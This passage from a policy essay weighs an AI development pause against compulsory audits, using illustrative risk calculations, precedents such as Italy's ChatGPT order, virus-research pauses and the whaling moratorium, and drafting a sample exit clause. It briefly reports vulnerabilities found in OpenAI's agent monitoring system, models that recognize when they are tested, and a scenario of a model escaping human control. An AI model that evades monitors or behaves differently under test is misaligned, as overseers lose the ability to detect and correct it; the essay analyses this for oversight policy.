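In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, but that METR has not verified this. In the notation above, the exercise provides fairly good evidence about d but almost none about a.

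California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a strong requirement for outside verification, officials may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) are more positive because they see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, but they still think California needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents.

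The European Commission has more power to act on a finding, since it can order a model off the market. But it first has to hear about the problem, and the AI Act's research exemption may excuse developers from reporting serious incidents with models they are still testing. Minor incidents like the ones Anthropic described in October may not count as serious, although a regulator could learn a lot from them.

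Current audits are therefore a weak substitute for a pause, mostly because nobody has to obey them. But a developer in court could propose compulsory audits instead, with full access and a regulator that could stop a release. A statute requiring such audits could raise *a* quite quickly. Raising *d* is harder because it depends on better tests, which a legislature cannot enact.

### Three rules for an uncertain alternative

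Let R_A be the risk that remains under audits and R_P the risk that remains under a pause. Nobody knows either figure, so a court needs a rule for comparing them. It could choose among three:

- Expected protection: the pause is unnecessary if the average of R_A, weighted by how likely each possible value is, is no higher than the average of R_P.
- Worst credible case: the pause is unnecessary if the highest credible R_A is no higher than the highest credible R_P.
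- Reasonable doubt: the pause stands if the legislature could reasonably believe that R_A is higher than R_P.

Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe over some fixed period is 2% without any new law. There is a 60% chance that audits work well and remove 90% of this risk, which leaves 0.2%. There is a 40% chance that they work badly and remove only 30%, which leaves 1.4%. The expected remaining risk is

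0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 1.4% = 0.68%.

A pause removes 95% of the risk it reaches, but a share λ of the risk leaks to developers it does not cover. The remaining risk is

R_P = 2% × [λ + 0.05 × (1 − λ)].

With 25% leakage, 0.575% remains, and with 40%, 0.86% does. These figures are all invented, but they show how much the result depends on the rule.

| Rule | Pause with 25% leakage | Pause with 40% leakage |
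|---|---|---|
| Expected protection | Stands (0.575% against 0.68%) | Fails (0.86% against 0.68%) |
| Worst credible case | Stands (0.575% against 1.4%) | Stands (0.86% against 1.4%) |
| Reasonable doubt | Stands | Stands |

Comparing expected protection has the advantage of using all the information, but the answer is very sensitive to the 60% chance of good audits, a figure nobody could defend in court with much confidence. A judge who put the chance at 70% would strike down the pause even with 25% leakage, while one who put it at 40% would uphold the pause even with 40% leakage.

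The worst-case rule avoids that problem but ignores how likely the worst case is. It is also easy to apply unfairly, to audits but not to the pause. A court that rejected audits for the same reason that controlled use of asbestos was rejected would also have to consider the worst credible pause. If leakage could plausibly exceed about 68%, the worst pause would leave more risk than the worst audits, and the pause would fail the test.

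The third rule is closest to what German and EU judges do. A 60% chance that audits are good falls far short of the clear proof that the German court wanted for testing in schools. The same rule would let a legislature choose audits, because it could also reasonably believe that leakage was high. So the rule mostly settles who decides, and does not help a legislature decide well.

### Discounts on the pause

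Leakage is only one of the reasons why a pause might achieve less than it promises. Some companies might break the rules without officials noticing. Companies might also catch up rapidly afterwards, using ideas and data they had saved up during the pause. Let e be the share of the covered risk that continues because of weak enforcement, and c the share of the pause's remaining benefit that later disappears through catch-up. Then

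R_P = 2% × [1 − 0.95 × (1 − λ) × (1 − e) × (1 − c)].

With 25% leakage, perfect enforcement and a 20% loss to catch-up, the remaining risk is 0.86%, the same as with 40% leakage and no catch-up. So a government could show that leakage is fairly low and still lose under the expected-protection rule.

The gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones gives a rough idea of how fast leakage might grow. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market, and that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. An American pause would cover Amazon if it reached the frontier,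 so the Chinese models matter more for leakage.

Three months is probably too low an estimate of the time an American pause would gain. Leading companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap to the true frontier is larger. Scher and colleagues' estimate of about six months and the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year therefore seem more realistic.

Suppose that a pause lasts T months and foreign developers need g months to catch up. They then spend T − g months ahead of the frozen American models. As a crude measure of leakage, take this time as a share of the whole pause:

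λ = (T − g) / T, or zero if g is longer than T.

| Length of the pause | Catch-up in 3 months | Catch-up in 6 months | Catch-up in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 24 months | 88% | 75% | 50% |

In the example, the pause offers better expected protection than audits only if leakage is below about 31%. On this measure, the pause could last at most about 1.4 times the catch-up time, which is a little over four months if foreign developers need three months to catch up and about 17 months if they need a year. The measure is too simple. It ignores that some companies would start moving work abroad at once, which would raise leakage, and that a foreign government might restrict its own developers once they reached the frontier, which would lower it. Still, a long pause in one country seems much harder to defend than a short one.

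The open-weight gap also limits how much audits can reduce risk. If an American company develops a dangerous ability and Moonshot publishes a model with the same ability three months later, audits of the American company will have protected people from that ability for only three months. The extra time is useful if people spend it on defences, such as repairing vulnerable software. Still, if the 2% includes the risk from foreign models, it is hard to see how American audits could remove 90% of it.

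### A short pause to test the audits

The government does not have to choose permanently between audits and a pause on today's evidence. It could pause for a few months, find out how well audits work, and then choose. If the tests reveal for certain whether audits are good, the government adopts audits when they leave 0.2% and keeps the pause when they do not. With 40% leakage, the expected risk is

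0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 0.86% = 0.464%.

This is better than audits alone (0.68%) or a pause alone (0.86%). The test does not have to be perfect. The table shows this for a test that is right 80% of the time, both when audits are good and when they are bad.

| Policy | Remaining risk with 25% leakage | Remaining risk with 40% leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Audits only | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Pause only | 0.575% | 0.86% |
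| Test with 80% accuracy, then choose | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Perfect test, then choose | 0.35% | 0.46% |

To be worth following, the test has to be right about 65% of the time if leakage is 40%, and about 60% of the time if leakage is 25%. These figures leave out any risk that arises during the test, so the short pause beats both alternatives only if this risk is smaller than the gain. For the 80% test, the gain is about 0.1 percentage points at either level of leakage.

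A government could run the test on models with planted dangers, and even five planted dangers would help distinguish good auditors from poor ones. Auditors who catch 90% of planted dangers would find at least four out of five about 92% of the time, while auditors who catch 30% would do so only 3% of the time. It is harder to know whether planted dangers resemble real ones. Auditors might be good at finding a flaw researchers added last month and still miss one that emerged by itself during training. The test would also measure only d, so the government would have to check separately whether companies act on what auditors find.

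A developer could reasonably reply that the government can test audits without pausing development. Development would continue under audits of unknown quality for a few months, and the government could still impose a pause if the results were bad. This option would keep much of the benefit in the table, because that much comes from the test.

The pause therefore has to reduce risk during the months of testing. A short pause can plausibly do so, because foreign developers have little time to catch up. Suppose leakage is 10% at first. If it stayed at that level for the full period, a pause would leave a risk of 0.29%, compared with 0.68% under untested audits. If testing takes a quarter of the period, pausing during the test lowers the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Rapid catch-up afterwards could cancel much of this reduction.

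Pausing during the test would also keep the results current for longer, a benefit the arithmetic leaves out. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, auditors who spend eleven weeks studying one generation of models may report their findings when the company is already using the next. This argument supports a pause of several months, but not an indefinite one.

### Does doubt about audits justify a pause?

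Supporters of a pause can argue that audits are promising but not yet as effective as a pause. They can also argue that an unnecessary pause is easier to correct than misplaced reliance on audits. If a government pauses development and audits turn out to be excellent, companies lose time and money and the public waits longer for better models. But if a government relies on audits and they miss a model that escapes human control, there may be no chance to try again. Companies also hold most of the evidence about whether audits work, so a company that withholds it from the court has little basis for objecting that the judges remain in doubt.

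Opponents of a pause reply that rejecting audits because they are unproven would justify any ban, since every safeguard for a new technology is unproven at first. A government could use the same argument to prohibit all AI research or to make a six-month pause permanent. Rejecting audits can also keep them unproven, because audits that nobody uses never build up a record. Supporters of a pause rarely ask for the same proof that a pause would work, although no country has ever paused frontier AI and nobody knows how much development would move elsewhere.

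Earlier proposals required more justification for strict rules. Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that licensing was warranted only where other approaches appeared inadequate. That standard requires some evidence that the other approaches are inadequate, though not proof. A pause is usually harsher than licensing, so it should require at least as much evidence.

There is now some evidence of this kind. Companies' best tests have saturated, a safeguard failed unnoticed for almost a year, and an outside evaluator lost access to data that it had planned to check. A developer could answer that most of these failures happened under voluntary arrangements, which a good statute would replace. That answer is convincing about access and enforcement, but much less so about models that recognize tests, because legally requiring companies to give evaluators access would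 not make the available tests work.

Doubts about the milder measure should still count, but the objection about "any ban" is right that doubts about the stricter one should count too. A government could cite actual incidents and measured acceleration to justify a pause on frontier models. The same evidence would not justify a ban on all AI research, which would also stop work on, say, small models that read medical scans. The government would also have to show that the pause itself was likely to help, as the WTO's material contribution test requires.

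The German court asked whether the state could have resolved the doubt about school testing, and a court should ask the same about AI companies. If a company redacts evidence or cancels a check, the court should hold the remaining uncertainty against it. Some uncertainty would remain even if companies and the government did all they could, because nobody yet knows how to find out what a model would do if it had conclusive evidence that it was not being tested. A legislature has as good a claim as a court to decide that question, provided that it applies the same scepticism to its own pause.

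## Temporary bans: review dates and conditions for lifting them

A short pause to test audits is useful only if it ends once the tests are done. Under WTO rules and German constitutional law, governments are expected to review temporary restrictions, but a restriction's own terms largely determine when it ends. Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT kept the service offline there for about a month. An American pause in funding for some virus research was supposed to last less than a year but lasted more than three. The moratorium on commercial whaling was due for reassessment by 1990 and is still in force.

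### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug let ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists the wider problems the authority suspected: OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for training models on it, and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT sometimes generated false information about people.

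On 30 March, the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). It exempted no particular use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video six days later and offered to make changes.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set out nine measures. OpenAI had to complete the first seven by 30 April, and the Garante would suspend its order as soon as OpenAI had done so. The company had to explain its training, let people object to the use of their data, change its stated legal basis and ask users their age. It also had to correct false information about people on request, or delete the data if correction was technically impossible. The deletion option mattered because OpenAI was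 still researching how to make corrections when it reported on 28 April that it had met all seven conditions. DW reported that ChatGPT returned to Italy that day.

The other two measures had later deadlines and caused more trouble. OpenAI was supposed to agree the content of a public information campaign with the Garante, but placed newspaper advertisements and gave an interview without doing so. The Garante objected, and in November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million, partly over the campaign. In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's authority, which had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024. The court annulled the decision on this ground alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken data protection law, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

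The Garante lost most of its leverage when ChatGPT came back online. It could have kept the service offline until the campaign was finished, but that would have burdened millions of users for something a fine could address. Separating urgent conditions from the rest seems proportionate, even though the later conditions proved hard to enforce.

### The pause in virus research

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, sometimes to find out whether it could evolve to cause a pandemic. On 17 October 2014, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or easier to spread through the air, in mammals. Safety lapses at federal laboratories that year prompted the pause (U.S. Government, 2014). Privately funded work could continue, but officials asked researchers to stop voluntarily.

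The pause did not cover computer models, isolated genes or most surveillance of natural viruses. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. KRCU Public Radio (2014) reported that by mid-December, officials had exempted five MERS studies that used mice and two flu studies. In the end, the pause affected 21 projects, and 10 of them received exemptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

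The government took responsibility for producing the missing evidence. An advisory board was to weigh the risks and benefits and compare the research with safer approaches. Officials allowed six months for this and three more for writing a policy, and the pause would end when the government adopted that policy. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and finished in June 2016, after about 20 months. The policy then took another 18 months, six times as long as planned. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 through its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), because the health department had issued its review framework.

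The framework replaced the pause with a milder measure, case-by-case review. One of its eight criteria was a necessity test that required researchers to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch objected that a researcher could always pass this test by asking whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, because only the dangerous experiment can answer that. A government can likewise define the aim of an AI pause so narrowly that only a pause would achieve it.

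Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, would have preferred to see the framework working before the pause ended. There was little to observe, though the idea sounds sensible. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four reviewed projects. Two, both stopped in 2014, regained their funding in 2019. Officials referred the other two for review in 2019 and 2024, and reviewers rejected the dangerous parts of both.

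### The second pause, from 2025

On 5 May 2025, the day before a new oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blames insufficient oversight under the previous administration; no new accident prompted the order. Agencies were to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until the new policy was ready, according to Lathrop GPM's *Trump Executive Order Restricts Funding for Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. This timing weakens the case that the suspension was necessary, because universities had already prepared for a milder measure and it was suspended before anyone could see how well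 it worked.

The replacement policy came out in summer 2026, most of a year late. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the policy bans federal funding for seven types of research on any pathogen and sends other doubtful projects to an independent board. Agencies have another 120 days to write detailed guidance. Forty projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half of them are on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

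Both suspensions were to last until the government adopted a policy. The 2017 policy let research resume after review, but the 2026 policy made much of the suspension permanent. Researchers can therefore infer very little from "until there is a policy" about whether they will ever be able to resume.

### The whaling moratorium

Whalers had hunted one species after another close to extinction, and scientists could not agree on how many whales were left in many populations. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, a treaty body, voted 25 to 7 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990, it also promised, it would assess the decision's effects on whale stocks and consider other limits.

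The moratorium did not cover indigenous subsistence hunting, countries that formally objected, or whales killed under research permits. Norway used its objection to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Japan killed thousands of whales under research permits and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research, but Japan began a new Antarctic programme the following year and continued its research whaling in the North Pacific.

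The commission's Scientific Committee had to produce the missing evidence and largely did so. It developed a cautious method for setting catch limits that accounted for uncertainty about whale numbers. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. The commission accepted the method a year later but would not use it until members agreed on inspection rules, and talks on those rules failed in the 2000s.

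The International Whaling Commission needs a three-quarters majority to change a catch limit, so just over a quarter of the voting members can keep the moratorium in place. Many members now oppose commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there are. A total ban may no longer be necessary to protect abundant stocks, such as some minke whales, because cautious limits might be enough, but only a catch limit of zero meets the aim of ending whaling. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

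Many humpback populations have recovered strongly, so the whaling moratorium was hardly a failure. But the promised review gave whaling countries no way to end it, however good the evidence became. Departures would do more damage to an international AI halt, because one major country leaving could undo most of the benefit.

### Four ways to end a restriction

These cases used several devices, which differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts.

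| Device | If nobody acts | Effect on necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The restriction ends | Limits how long an unnecessary restriction can last |
| Duty to review | It continues | Produces evidence about milder measures, but somebody still has to use it |
| Condition the regulated party can meet | It continues for anyone who has not met the condition | Offers a milder measure to anyone willing to adopt it |
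| Condition on the state of science | It continues | The restriction stays necessary as long as nobody can show that a milder measure works |

A restriction can become unnecessary without any change in the law. A pause (M) is unnecessary once there is evidence that audits (A), which burden people less, are at least as effective (E(A) ≥ E(M) in the earlier notation). An expiry date makes the legislature repeat this comparison before it renews the pause. Without an expiry date, a review may show that audits work, but the pause continues unless a court or the legislature acts on the finding.

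Italy's conditions were the easiest to reconcile with the necessity test, because OpenAI could end the ban by adopting the milder measures itself. Such a condition is fair only if it addresses the danger and the company can meet it. Requiring a developer to prove that superintelligence is safe would look similar, but whether the developer could do so would depend on scientific progress.

A law that lifts a ban when a scientific condition is met should also say who decides whether the condition has been met. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose flu experiments had started much of the controversy, told NPR in 2014 that putting numbers on the risks and benefits would be close to impossible and that the result would still be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

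The choice of default depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the chance that a pause is still needed at the deadline, H the harm from ending it too early, and C the cost of continuing it unnecessarily. If nobody makes a decision, letting the pause lapse is better only if

p × H < (1 − p) × C.

If ending an AI pause too early would do 100 times as much harm as ending it too late, the pause should lapse only if the probability that it is still needed is below about 1%. This is a strong argument against letting a pause expire by default. But it ignores how the default affects officials, who have little reason to hurry if the pause continues automatically. A better default may be a milder restriction that neither side especially wants.

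### A sample exit clause

The following clause, for an American pause, combines three of the devices. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Trial.** Within five months of the start of the pause, an independent board shall give auditors 60 test models. Forty shall contain a planted danger, and the board shall not tell the auditors which.
2. **Condition.** The audit system passes if auditors find at least 33 of the 40 dangers and wrongly flag no more than 4 of the 20 sound models. A developer passes if, in an unannounced drill, it stops using a model within 48 hours of an auditor's order.
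3. **Decision.** The Secretary of Commerce shall publish the results and decide within 30 days. If the audit system passes, the Secretary shall end the pause for every developer that has passed the drill and accepts compulsory audits.
4. **Extension.** If the audit system fails, the Secretary may extend the pause by three months and shall order a new trial within that time. The Secretary may do this twice.
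5. **Default.** If the Secretary misses a deadline, or if the pause reaches 12 months without a new vote in Congress, it becomes a waiting period. Developers may then train new models but may not release them or use them for AI research for 90 days after training. The waiting period expires after a year.
6. **Cooperation.** A developer that withholds information the board needs for the trial remains paused until it supplies it.

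The trial tests whether auditors notice dangers, and the drill tests whether companies act on what auditors find. The trial includes sound models so that auditors can't pass by calling everything dangerous. Auditors who catch 90% of planted dangers would have about a 96% chance of finding at least 33, compared with about 6% for auditors who catch 70%. Over three trials, however, the weaker auditors would have about a 16% chance of reaching that score at least once. The board should therefore use new dangers each time and perhaps raise the pass mark after a failure.

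Twelve months may also be too long. If foreign developers could catch up in six months, the earlier calculation suggests that a pause stops being better than audits after about nine months.

### Exit terms in the AI proposals

| Proposal | What ends the restriction | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's pause | Rules that allow training to resume are ready | The US government | It continues |
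| International halt | Superintelligence can be developed safely | Coalition governments, led by the United States and China | It continues |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days pass | An agency may extend it | It ends |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | January at the earliest, later if safety progress is unsatisfactory | Anthropic | No rule |
| FRONTIER Act final order | 90 days pass without a new finding of risk | The Secretary of Commerce | It ends |
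| Sample clause | Audits and developers pass their tests | The Secretary of Commerce | It becomes a waiting period |

The AI Futures Project's proposed pause most closely resembles the American virus pauses, because it would last until the government finishes writing other rules. The group expects some of those rules to need little preparation, so the pause might be short. But officials expected to finish the virus policies quickly too, and the proposal has no deadline. The group also thinks the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The pause could end under this separate condition while development was still dangerous.

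The condition for lifting the international halt is partly scientific. Scher and colleagues quote a 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe, as well as strong public support. The condition suits the danger they have in mind, but "broad" is undefined, so a few respected dissenters might keep the ban in place for decades. The statement's supporters might accept that, since they think the alternative could be extinction.

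Amodei's waiting period has the clearest end, although the actual date depends on how readily the agency extends it. The FRONTIER Act's terms are stricter for the government, which must justify each renewal with current facts, but they apply to particular models that officials consider dangerous. Congress could use the same renewal rule for a general pause, but officials might not be able to find new evidence every 90 days about models that nobody is allowed to build.

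### Research during a pause

A pause can prevent the research needed to lift it. Under the simplest version of the AI Futures Project's pause, safety researchers at companies could run hardly any experiments, although the group would like to reserve some compute for them if possible.

A research exemption can be too narrow or too broad. The virus pause stopped work with MERS-infected mice, which scientists need for testing treatments, until officials made exceptions two months later. The whaling moratorium's research exemption was so broad that it became a way to continue the hunt. An AI law could exempt a fixed amount of compute for named experiments and require the results to be published. The sample clause would need such an exemption because somebody has to train the test models.

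The objection is harder to answer if Amodei's argument about the weak models of 2023 also applies to today's models. If they are too weak for researchers to learn from them how to control superintelligence, a complete halt could make the scientific condition for lifting it impossible to meet. Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that building stronger models to find out is the gamble they want to avoid. The sample clause sets an easier condition, which can be tested on existing models. But a pass would show only that auditors can handle models of roughly that strength, so Congress would have to require new trials as models improved.

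### Who gains from delay

A fixed expiry date could instead reward companies for waiting. A developer that knows the pause will end in 12 months has little reason to help auditors before then. It could spend the time preparing its next training run and lobbying against renewal. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could also leave a large stock of unused computing power, which might cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It has proposed that countries be able to destroy each other's computing power as a deterrent.

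Open-ended conditions also reward officials for delay. The American government missed its own deadlines for both virus policies, and most of the harm fell on researchers. A legislature should therefore identify who would benefit from inaction and make sure that party has the most to lose by stalling. Under the sample clause, the pause ends if the Secretary ignores the deadline, but it continues for a developer that withholds evidence.

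Supporters of a pause could still object that the clause lets training resume after three failed trials, with only a waiting period. Three failures would be strong evidence for renewing the pause, but a deadlocked Congress might fail to renew it. If legislators feared deadlock more than an unnecessary pause, they could let the pause continue after a failed trial and keep the waiting period as the default only when officials had not run the trial.
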